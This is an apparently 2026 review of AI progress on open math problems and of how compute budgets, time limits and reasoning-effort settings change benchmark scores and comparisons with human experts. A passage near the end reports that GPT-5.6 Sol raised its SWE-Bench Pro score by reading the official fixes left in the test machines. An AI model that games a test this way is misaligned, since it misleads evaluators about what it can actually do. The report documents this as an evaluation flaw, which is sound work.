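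OpenAI's next release, in October, included the number of problems attempted. An unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 research problems and produced 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Dividing the number of groups by the number of problems gives a rate of about 9.3%. The rate is lower under stricter standards, because *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and that 42% came with a complete Lean proof.

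| Attempt in 2026 | Problems tried | What counts as a success | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, public models | 10 | experts accepted the proof | 2 | 20% |
| First Proof, OpenAI's internal model | 10 | OpenAI thinks the proof may be right | 5 | 50% |
| OpenAI's ten solutions | about 500, by rumor | published solution | 10 | about 2% |
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
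| The same release | about 4,000 | claimed full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| The same release | about 4,000 | complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

First Proof's organizers fixed the set of problems in advance, but ten problems give only a very rough estimate of the success rate. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. The October rate is much more precise for its own list of problems, but it might not apply to another list, and an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%.

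Even the strictest figure, 3.9%, is remarkable because these were open research problems. By Leech and colleagues' count, the successes included 90 of the 500 problems that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, so the model did more than search for exceptions to conjectures. By October 10, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier.

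The reported setup and computing were also modest. Dent (2026) notes in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* put the average computing per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate to cost $100 to $1,000.

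That average covers only the attempts that produced results, and more than nine in ten produced none. If the failures used as much computing as the successes, each published result took about 32 hours, counting the failures. One of the most striking results, which proved part of the Riemann hypothesis six weeks before Alpöge's full proof, came from outside the standard procedure and so probably took much more than three hours.

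### What FrontierMath did and did not foretell

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, uses hard problems with answers that the testers know and a program can check. Its hardest tier, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. The best model scored about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the same month as the gold medals. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI system had yet solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best models now score too close to the maximum for the tier to distinguish between them.

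This rise was a better warning than the Olympiad results because it showed that models were quickly learning to handle long calculations in specialized fields, one of the things Litt and Riehl doubted. But it didn't indicate how often a model would succeed on open problems. Weeks after GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score, results were published for just 9.3% of the 4,000 research problems that another OpenAI model had attempted.

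The gap between scores on FrontierMath and results on open problems makes sense. Mathematicians have already solved every FrontierMath problem, so existing methods are enough to solve them, and a model can get credit for a correct answer without proving it. Neither advantage applies to open problems. Also, two models could both score near 100% on a saturated benchmark even if one solves 5% of open problems and the other solves 50%.

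The saturated benchmark also did little to help forecasters predict when problems would be solved. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Williams, but the Riemann hypothesis was solved in November.

Such scores don't measure some parts of research. In *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* (2025), Epoch AI said it could not measure whether a model makes interesting conjectures, generalizes existing results, or applies techniques from one field to a seemingly unrelated one. The famous results of 2026 are mostly weak evidence about whether models can make interesting conjectures, because people had already posed the problems, including the Riemann hypothesis 167 years earlier.

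### Why mathematics may be a favorable case

Mathematicians can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Riehl wanted AI proofs only if a computer could verify them, and in 2025 thought the field had not quite reached that point. Alpöge's proof, which has 17 million lines of Lean and which no human has read through, met that condition.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes the check, which took about a day. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proved was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers, some written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

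The comparison with Mathlib's statement was essential because a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file. People still have to check that this statement is the problem they meant. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed this for the October release.

Failed attempts also do little harm in mathematics. A wrong proof wastes computing power and perhaps a referee's time, but the developer can discard it, and one correct proof settles a problem however many attempts came before it. OpenAI therefore had hundreds of results to publish with a 9.3% success rate, whereas an assistant that got 9.3% of a company's invoices right would be useless.

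Checking a proof does less to help mathematicians understand it. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis, after it was proved, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Tao argues that mathematicians should put less weight on being first to prove something and more on digesting proofs, which includes explaining them and finding the right proof to replace the original one. Mathematicians still have much of that work to do on Alpöge's proof.

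People disagree about how far the success will extend beyond mathematics. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Williams thinks models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, since no program can check a wedding plan the way Lean checks a proof, and a wedding can't be repeated 4,000 times to select the best result.

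## How much does a larger computing budget raise a score?

The companies behind the mathematics results of 2026 disclosed only part of the computing they used. Testers have to run the same models on the same tasks with different budgets to find out how much computing affects scores. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, did this on a large scale in 2026 and found that the effect depends heavily on the task. Ten times as many tokens raised scores by about 12 points on hard mathematics problems, while several hundred times as many added almost nothing on medical questions.

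### Seven benchmarks and up to 100 million tokens

The main experiment in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) tested three models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the scores are out of date, but how the scores changed with the computing budget is still informative.

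The six models worked on five benchmarks. The researchers added AISI's earlier data from two cybersecurity tests, which covered ten models and five models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Kind of task | Token limit per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 86 | jobs on a computer's command line | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | changes to real software | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 12 | hard mathematics with program-checked answers | 10 million |
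| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | expert-level questions from many fields | 5 million |
| HealthBench | 100 | difficult medical conversations | 10 million |
| Cyber CTFs | 71 | short, separate security challenges | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | 1 | a long security exercise in 32 steps | 100 million |

In the main experiment, each model attempted each task five times in each of two conditions, for a total of almost 24,000 runs. In one condition the harness returned the score of the model's submitted answer, and in the other it returned only a confirmation that the answer had been saved.

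The limits cover the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. Yang and colleagues counted only the tokens the model writes, so the token counts in the two studies are not directly comparable. An agent rereads its history at each step, which uses tokens quickly. On SWE-Bench Pro, 50 steps took about 473,000 tokens and 250 steps took about 16 million, or about 34 times as many, probably because the history was much longer by the later steps.

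A long run can also fill the context window, which is the most text a model can read at once. Without a way around this limit, the run has to end even if most of its token budget is left. The smallest window among these models was 200,000 tokens. Whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens, the harness used a technique called context compaction, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the earlier steps.

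The models could submit up to 999 answers in a run. To prevent loops, the harness ended a run if another model classified at least three submissions in a row as the same in substance. McFadyen and colleagues kept all of these methods simple and did not tailor them to each benchmark, so they regard their results as a lower bound on what extra computing can achieve.

### How to build a curve from single runs

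Measuring scores at ten different budgets doesn't take ten sets of runs. McFadyen and colleagues let each run continue until it finished or hit the limit, and recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first reached its best score. They could then work out the score at every smaller budget. For run $i$, the score at a budget of $t$ tokens is

$$S_i(t) = s_i \, \mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

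Here $s_i$ is the best score of the run, and $\kappa_i$ is the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. The symbol $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. On most of the benchmarks, $s_i$ is 1 if any submitted answer was right and 0 if none was. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, it is the score of the best answer. The cumulative success curve is the average over all $N$ runs:

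$$S_{\text{agg}}(t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i(t)$$

Suppose a model attempts a task four times, with a limit of 10 million tokens per run. One run succeeds after 200,000 tokens, another after 3 million and a third after 8 million, while the fourth fails. The success rate is then 25% with a limit of 200,000 tokens, 50% with 3 million and 75% with 8 million. A tester who had set the limit at 1 million would have reported 25%, without learning that two of the three failed runs would have succeeded with more tokens.

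The curve can never fall, because a run keeps its credit for a right answer even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. A user who takes the final answer may therefore get worse results than the curve shows. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. The curve also relies on the assumption that a run with a small limit would go the same way as the beginning of a long run, but a model that knew it had few tokens left might work differently.

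To judge whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling of the budget:

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

The cap is the token limit, and $y$ is the score at a given token budget. $g_{\text{cap}}$ is the number of points the score gains per tenfold increase in tokens. The remaining growth counted as weak if $g_{\text{cap}}$ was below 1, meaning the last doubling of tokens added less than about 0.3 points.

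### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The table compares scores at budgets typical of published evaluations with scores at AISI's larger budgets. The figures after "±" show the spread around the average gain across models. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget, which makes the rows easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Typical published budget (tokens) | AISI's budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
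|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The two large gains are uncertain. On both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread is almost as large as the gain, so a given model might not gain 12 points. The study also used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is between one and two problems. McFadyen and colleagues add that the newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training.

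TerminalBench scores rose only slightly with extra computing, but the budget grew by only 37%. At the same rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points. This extrapolates far beyond a small increase, but all six models were still improving by more than 1 point per tenfold increase when they reached the limit. On SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, the average score rose by only 0.3 points even though the budget nearly doubled.

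The typical budgets are partly estimates. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources for these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit. Testers usually limit TerminalBench by time, from ten minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task, and SWE-Bench Pro by the number of steps, from 50 to 250. The researchers converted these limits into tokens by checking how many their own runs had used at each limit. This gave ranges of roughly 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 0.5 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. The gains in the table are measured from the top of each range.

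This explains an apparent contradiction with AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 blog post about the same research. The post reports that larger budgets raised performance on the same two software benchmarks by about 25%. That increase is measured from 1 million tokens, near the bottom of the ranges, to 10 million, so most of the improvement came at budgets that some published evaluations already allow. The post doesn't specify whether 25% means percentage points or a relative increase. For example, a rise from 52% to 65% would be 13 percentage points but a 25% relative increase.

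A larger budget will probably help a software agent quite a lot if it currently stops at 1 million tokens, but doubling the budget of an agent that can already use 16 million is likely to waste money, at least with models and a harness like these.

Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while those of later models mostly kept rising. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer models' advantage came mainly from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. The newer models used fewer tokens per solution on only four of the six benchmarks in that analysis. AISI found that newer models still did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

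A budget that was reasonable when testers chose it can later become too low. PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark from April 2025, asks agents to replicate machine-learning papers. The best agents at the time stopped improving after a few hours, so it made some sense to give them less time than the human experts. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr expected the models of April 2026 to use a much larger budget effectively.

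### Why the medical scores levelled off

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, though there was still room to improve. A grading model checked each answer against criteria that physicians had written for that conversation. The median best score in a run was 0.38 out of 1, and no answer met every criterion.

According to AISI, extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work. A model that writes a program can run it, read the error and fix the fault, so more tokens allow more rounds of correction. The HealthBench models had no tools and no patient to ask. They could reread and reconsider an answer, but nothing in the test would reveal a mistake they had missed.

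Self-checking can't be the whole explanation, though. The models also had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam, yet their scores rose by 8.3 points even without feedback. Each question on that exam has one short correct answer, so a model can try many answers and get credit if any is right. A medical answer has to satisfy several criteria at once, which makes a lucky guess less likely. Revising an answer did help on HealthBench, but nearly all of the benefit came within three submissions.

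McFadyen and colleagues warn that a flat curve may reflect their protocol. On HealthBench, every run without feedback ended because the model was repeating itself, and none reached the limit of 10 million tokens. With feedback, only 0.5% of runs reached it. The models ran out of new answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether 10 million tokens of useful work would help. A harness that had the model argue against its first answer or consult medical literature might have produced a rising curve.

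Early stopping doesn't sufficiently explain this either, because the same rule ended 98% of the no-feedback runs on Humanity's Last Exam, where scores rose. The researchers mention that the models may have lacked the necessary medical knowledge, which no amount of reasoning supplies, or that the grading may have been too coarse to reward better answers. There is some evidence of a grading problem. When two stronger models regraded a sample of the HealthBench answers, their average scores differed by up to 0.15, which is large compared with a median of 0.38.

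On other kinds of task, too, a low score can have causes besides the budget. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had to build a cheap tool, such as a small model, to do a large job in their place. When the researchers let the agents go over budget, GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its score on one task and reached 90% of what the same model scored by doing the work directly. But most agents' tools still scored lower than direct work did, for reasons unrelated to the budget. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, used a small ready-made model on that task without training it further.

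### Longer time horizons from the same models

The budget also affects time horizons, which many people use to follow the speed of AI progress. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes how METR's method works. Testers take tasks with known human completion times and fit an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the model's successes and failures. In symbols, the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time $h$ is

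$$P(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \log_2 h)}}$$

The values $a$ and $b$ come from the data. Setting $P(h)$ to one half gives the 50% horizon, whose base-2 logarithm is $a/b$. AISI's post uses an 80% horizon, whose base-2 logarithm is $(a - \ln 4)/b$. This horizon is shorter because it requires the model to be more reliable.

To find the horizon at a smaller budget, AISI counts a run as a success only if it succeeded within that number of tokens. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a run that succeeded after 20 million counts as a failure. This shifts the fitted curve toward shorter tasks, even though the model and its runs are the same.

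On AISI's suite of short cybersecurity tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raised the 80% horizon of the best models as of mid-2026 from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Another recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

The larger budget also made progress look faster. AISI had earlier estimated, with the limit of 2.5 million tokens, that horizons on these tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released in the year before the July 2026 post, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A trend 60% steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. If these rates held for two years, horizons would grow roughly 34-fold at the slower rate and nearly 290-fold at the faster one.

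A fixed budget affects long tasks most because they need more tokens. AISI compared the human time for each task with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks. The relationship was approximately a power law:

$$\text{tokens needed} \propto h^{\beta}, \qquad \beta \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0$$

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times the tokens if $\beta = 1$, and about five times as many if $\beta = 0.7$. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, but it holds for the successful runs that used the fewest tokens. This suggests that long tasks require more work and that the agents are not just wasting tokens on them.

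Suppose a one-hour task needs 2 million tokens and $\beta = 1$, so a ten-hour task needs 20 million. A limit of 2.5 million tokens is then enough for the one-hour task but stops the ten-hour task after about an eighth of the work. A real example is AISI's exercise The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed it under a 2.5 million limit.

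However, if the budget alone had limited the models, the power law implies that 20 times the tokens would have let them complete tasks between 20 and 72 times as long. The horizon grew only about sevenfold. This rough comparison suggests that the models failed many of the longer tasks for other reasons, such as taking a wrong approach and not recovering.

### The case for plotting performance against budget

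In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the AI researcher Noam Brown argues that a single benchmark score obscures both what models can do and trends that matter for safety. Brown proposes that evaluators instead publish curves showing how performance changes with computing budget. Brown also wants AI companies' preparedness frameworks, which set out the precautions that dangerous abilities require, to account for realistic use of large budgets. Otherwise, a company that tests for a dangerous ability with a small budget could miss something that a well-funded attacker would find.

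AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier 2026 post on work with the security company Irregular, supports this concern. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Runs with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so an attacker would not need to be especially well funded.

METR (2026) considers a score at one fixed level of spending sufficient for most purposes if performance reliably levels off at a fairly low level of spending. HealthBench seems to meet this condition in AISI's setup, but TerminalBench doesn't, so a tester would have to guess how much higher its scores would go with more spending.

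The curves also need careful reading because most have a logarithmic budget axis, on which each equal step multiplies the budget by the same factor. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points, which looks like a steady climb on such a chart. If each doubling added 3 points, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would add about 13 points, but gaining another 13 would take a budget of a billion tokens. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that many people have misread such charts and become more excited than the results justified.

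MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* argues that extra tokens bring diminishing returns and that performance eventually stops improving. AISI's data also show diminishing returns per token, but it is less clear that performance stops improving, because all ten models on the short cybersecurity tasks were still gaining at 50 million tokens. Curves like Brown's are a good way to settle this for a particular model and benchmark, because they show whether the score was still rising where the test ended.

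Irregular proposed choosing a budget by calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. With a very small budget almost nothing succeeds, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical for a user, but it may be too low for a safety tester, who needs to know whether the model can succeed at all.

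The budget can also change which model scores highest. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, October 2026), a study by Alibaba researchers, tested eight models on 82 tasks that involve operating a computer. It then applied a range of spending caps to the recorded runs and gave no points to runs that cost more than the cap. Qwen3.8-Flash scored highest at low budgets. As the budget rose, the lead passed to GLM-5.3-Flash, then to Gemini 3.8 Flash and finally to GPT-6 Astra.

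| Model | Score (partial credit) | Tasks fully completed | Average cost per task | Tokens written per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 60.5 | 27.6% | about $0.38 | 159,600 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.7 | 46.3% | about $15.26 | 31,900 |

GPT-6 Astra cost 40 times as much per task and scored 15 points higher. It wrote a fifth as many tokens, so it would look like the economical choice on a chart with written tokens on the horizontal axis. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which also tests agents that operate computers, includes such a chart. Tokens are a reasonable unit for comparing one model with itself at different budgets, as AISI did, but dollars are more useful to a buyer choosing between models with very different prices.

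### Larger tasks and more spending on the same task

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, separates two reasons for the rising cost of running AI systems. The systems now complete larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them. They may also cost a larger fraction of what a person would cost for the same task. Redwood Research reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains from spending a larger fraction. It argues that people mix up the two reasons when they worry that, if the best scores need ever larger budgets, AI systems might become too expensive to use just as they become capable.

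Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour. If a system spends $5 on a one-hour task and $50 on a ten-hour task, its spending rises tenfold but stays at 5% of the expert's fee. If another system fails the one-hour task with $5 but succeeds with $60, its cost rises to 60% of the fee, and a few more improvements of that kind would make it more expensive than the expert. The first system doesn't face this limit, because it could move on to hundred-hour tasks at the same 5%.

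Redwood Research expects both patterns to appear in any one model. Up to a certain task length, the model's costs should rise in proportion to human costs. Beyond that length, longer tasks should take disproportionately more computing. A better model would keep costs proportional for longer tasks. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind. It considers the Olympiad gold medals a likely exception, since they probably depended on much more computing relative to human cost. The article's charts use invented data to illustrate the idea, so they aren't evidence that progress followed this pattern.

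AISI's power law provides some of the missing evidence. An exponent of 1.0 or below means that the tokens needed for a successful run grow no faster than the time a human needs for the task, as Redwood Research expected where returns are proportional. But the 80% horizon grew only sevenfold when the token limit grew twentyfold, which looks more like diminishing returns.

The cost was still low compared with human work. An expert paid $100 an hour would cost $1,400 for a 14-hour task, while AISI's most expensive run in the earlier tests cost less than $60. Newer models may cost more per token, but the price would have to rise more than twentyfold before such a run cost as much as the expert.

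A reader of Redwood Research's article suggested comparing how quickly costs and time horizons double. If costs double faster, AI systems are getting more expensive relative to people. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that the dollar cost of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly, so a result that takes 50 million tokens from an expensive model this year may be an early sign of what a cheap model will do in a year or two.

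## How do time limits and longer thinking change the comparison with people?

Tests that compare AI systems with people often give both the same number of hours. In 2025, for example, OpenAI gave its model the same two 4.5-hour sessions that contestants get at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The conditions still differ, because a developer can fit much more of a model's work into an hour by using faster chips or running more copies, and a person has no equivalent option. The choice of deadline can also affect the result, because on some long tasks AI systems have led early and people have overtaken them later.

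### What fits into an hour

If a provider's servers generate 50 tokens a second for each copy of a model, one copy produces 180,000 tokens in an hour. On chips four times as fast, it produces 720,000. A hundred copies on the slower chips produce 18 million in total. If the servers are busy, the model may spend part of the hour waiting in a queue. Verma notes that response times depend on the workload, how the software manages memory, and the scheduler, which sets the order in which requests run.

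Agents also wait for their tools. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, therefore count the waiting as well as the writing. For a task with $N$ steps, the total time is

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (g_i + d_i)$$

where $g_i$ is the time the model spends writing at step $i$, and $d_i$ is the delay before the tool responds. They had six sizes of the Qwen3 model play text adventure games on fixed hardware, and varied how long the game took to respond. In the game Detective, with no delay and 50 to 120 seconds to play, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) beat models with 14 and 32 billion. It was faster, so it got more turns. When each response took about 50 seconds, all the models got a similar number of turns, and the largest model scored highest in all four games. The speed of the game therefore decided which model won.

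### Scores as curves over spending

Comparing what each side spends avoids part of this problem. Let $s_H(x)$ be the score a person reaches after spending $x$, and $s_A(x)$ the score an AI system reaches. Spending is usually measured in dollars and ideally covers everything the work uses, including wages, tokens, and any computers rented for experiments. A published result typically gives one point on each curve, often at different amounts of spending.

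As an invented example, suppose a person's score rises by 2.5 points an hour, while an AI system scores 20 points after one hour and gains 5 more each time its working time doubles.

| Hours worked | Person's score | AI system's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 20 | 35 |
| 16 | 40 | 40 |
| 32 | 80 | 45 |

The AI system would score five times as high as the person if the test ended after two hours, but the person would be far ahead if it ran for 32 hours.

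Now suppose the person costs $80 an hour and the AI system $25. At $1,600 both score 50 points, the person after 20 hours and the AI system after 64. With less money than that the AI system does better, and with more the person does. This crossing point is called the expenditure horizon:

$$X = \sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\}$$

$X$ is the largest budget at which the AI system does at least as well as a person with the same budget.

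Another measure, $s_H^{-1}(s_A(x))$, is what a person would have to spend to match the AI system's score. After 32 hours the AI system has spent $800 and scored 45 points. The person needs 18 hours to score 45, which costs $1,440.

A buyer who knows what quality they need can instead compare the costs of reaching a fixed score $s$:

$$\frac{s_H^{-1}(s)}{s_A^{-1}(s)}$$

Scoring 30 points costs $960 for the person and $100 for the AI system, so the ratio of the person's cost to the AI system's is 9.6. For 60 points, the person costs $1,920, while the AI system needs 256 hours and $6,400, so the ratio falls to 0.3. This ratio can still be calculated if the AI system is better at every budget, but the expenditure horizon then has no finite value.

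### RE-Bench, where people overtook AI

RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark from METR, has seven tasks in machine-learning research engineering. Its first results resembled the invented example. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* (2025), the best AI systems scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. When both had 32 hours, the people outscored the AI systems by two to one.

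Newer models do far better on these tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives pass rates calculated from METR's published run logs. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 97% of the time, compared with 62% for Claude Opus 4.5, 38% for GPT-5 and 7% for o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. The pass mark is now too low to distinguish among the strongest models. Because these results are pass-or-fail, they can't be placed on the 2024 curves or show whether a person with 32 hours would still win.

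### PaperBench and the four-to-one time budget

In *PaperBench*, OpenAI's benchmark on replicating machine-learning papers, people and AI models worked under conditions that differed in many ways. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. The best human attempts averaged 41.4% on three papers, and o1 scored 26.6% on the same three.

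| Condition | People | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | 48 hours, part-time over up to four weeks | 12 hours in the main experiment, 36 in an extended run |
| Attempts | three per paper, best one counted | three per paper, averaged |
| Choice of papers | those they felt most confident about | all assigned |
| Tools | internet and AI assistants such as ChatGPT | internet, command line and Python |
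| Chip for experiments | one A10, or a faster A100 for four attempts | one A10 |

People had another advantage besides the extra time. After a week, the researchers continued only the best of the three attempts at each paper, while o1's score is an average. However, people's recorded hours included time when their machines ran experiments unattended.

In the extended run, o1 led at first, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour, and people were ahead after 24 hours. Starace and colleagues suggest that people started slowly because they were digesting the paper. If so, people's early scores may be lower than they would get under a short deadline, because someone with only two hours would probably skip most of the reading and start coding.

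joelbkr, writing from METR, uses PaperBench as an example of benchmarks that give AI too little working time. People had four times the 12-hour limit of the main experiment and scored about twice as high as the best agent. That two-to-one figure seems to come from different sets of papers, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent, scored 21.0% on all 20. On the same three papers, people scored about 1.6 times as high as o1.

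More time would probably not have helped o1 much, because it had already levelled off. joelbkr's argument is mainly about newer models, and the post gives two other examples:

- PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours on one chip to train a language model further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher.
- WeirdML's 19 machine-learning tasks would each take a person a few hours, or hundreds of dollars of work, by its creator's estimate. Agents spend at most a few dollars per run.

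PostTrainBench shows that raising a time limit may have no effect, because its agents didn't use all the time they had. Longer runs tended to score higher, but this is weak evidence that the extra time raised the scores, since an agent may keep working because it has found something promising.

joelbkr proposes letting an AI system work until its score levels off or, if cost matters, until it has spent more than a person would for the same task. The first rule suits a tester who wants to find the limit of what a model can do. The second suits an employer deciding whom to give the work to, and it would allow far more computing than most benchmarks do. A 12-hour o1 run on PaperBench cost about $400. If an expert charges $100 an hour, 48 hours cost $4,800, so people had a twelvefold advantage in money, compared with fourfold in time.

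In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (April 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues ran newer models on all 20 papers, with 24 hours for each. The results are only roughly comparable with the 41.4% human score, which covers just three papers.

| System | Score | Average cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 29.45% | $33.05 |
| GLM-5, basic harness | 22.58% | $4.90 |
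| GLM-5, harness that prevents stopping early | 22.37% | $54.90 |
| GLM-5, Chen and colleagues' harness | 33.73% | $12.20 |

These costs support joelbkr's claim that agents spend very little compared with people. At $100 an hour, $33.05 pays for about 20 minutes of an expert's time. But making GLM-5 keep working cost eleven times as much and didn't raise its score. The best result came from a harness that kept better records of earlier experiments, at less than a quarter of that cost. So low spending alone doesn't prove that a score is too low.

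### Reasoning-effort settings

Many models have a reasoning-effort setting, with levels such as low, medium, high and extra high (often written "xhigh"). At a higher level, a model usually reasons longer before it answers, and an agent may also plan more, call more tools and check its work more. People have no exact equivalent, so reports comparing models with people should state which setting the model used.

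The benefit of longer thinking varies widely between tasks and models. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests whether models can tell which meaning a word has in a sentence. Going from low to extra-high effort raised GPT-5.5's score only from 95.0% to 95.6%. Higher effort raised the score of the much weaker GPT-5 Nano from 77.0% to 84.3%.

But longer reasoning doesn't always raise a low score much. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) uses 85 visual puzzles on which people do far better than models. Raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to extra-high effort cost nearly a hundred times as much per puzzle but increased accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%. Claude Fable 5's accuracy didn't improve with 31 times the spending. Longer reasoning helped little because the models failed to get the right details from the images.

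*SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which tests scientific judgment in agents that run experiments, found that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models improved steeply as they reasoned more, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. At low effort, Claude Fable 5.2's main score was 12 times worse than at its default setting, though this result comes from a single run per task.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared effort levels for eight models on four benchmarks. On TerminalBench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra high. The higher setting gained five tasks but lost eight that the model had solved at high effort. Each task ran only once per level, and a check with repeated runs found such losses about as often as chance would produce, so the three-task drop is not good evidence that extra effort did harm.

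The evidence on cost is much clearer. Sun and colleagues looked at tasks that a model solved at every effort level, so extra effort could not raise the success rate. On SWE-Bench Pro, the average cost of such a task for GPT-5.6 Sol rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high. The largest increase for any model and benchmark was 42-fold. Turning reasoning off can also raise the cost. On one set of these tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls per task with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, which made the run without reasoning more than four times as expensive.

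Higher effort can also raise a score because the model finds the answer instead of working it out. The original SWE-Bench Pro test machines contained each project's history, including the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, so part of its apparent skill came from finding the fix. A person using the same machine might have looked there too, so a fair human baseline would need the same restrictions.

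### Cut-off answers and visible clocks

A length limit can undo the benefit of longer thinking. In Verma's test, Qwen3-8B had reasoning turned on and a limit of 256 tokens, and it used all 256 tokens on reasoning. It wrote no answers and scored 8.4% on grade-school mathematics.

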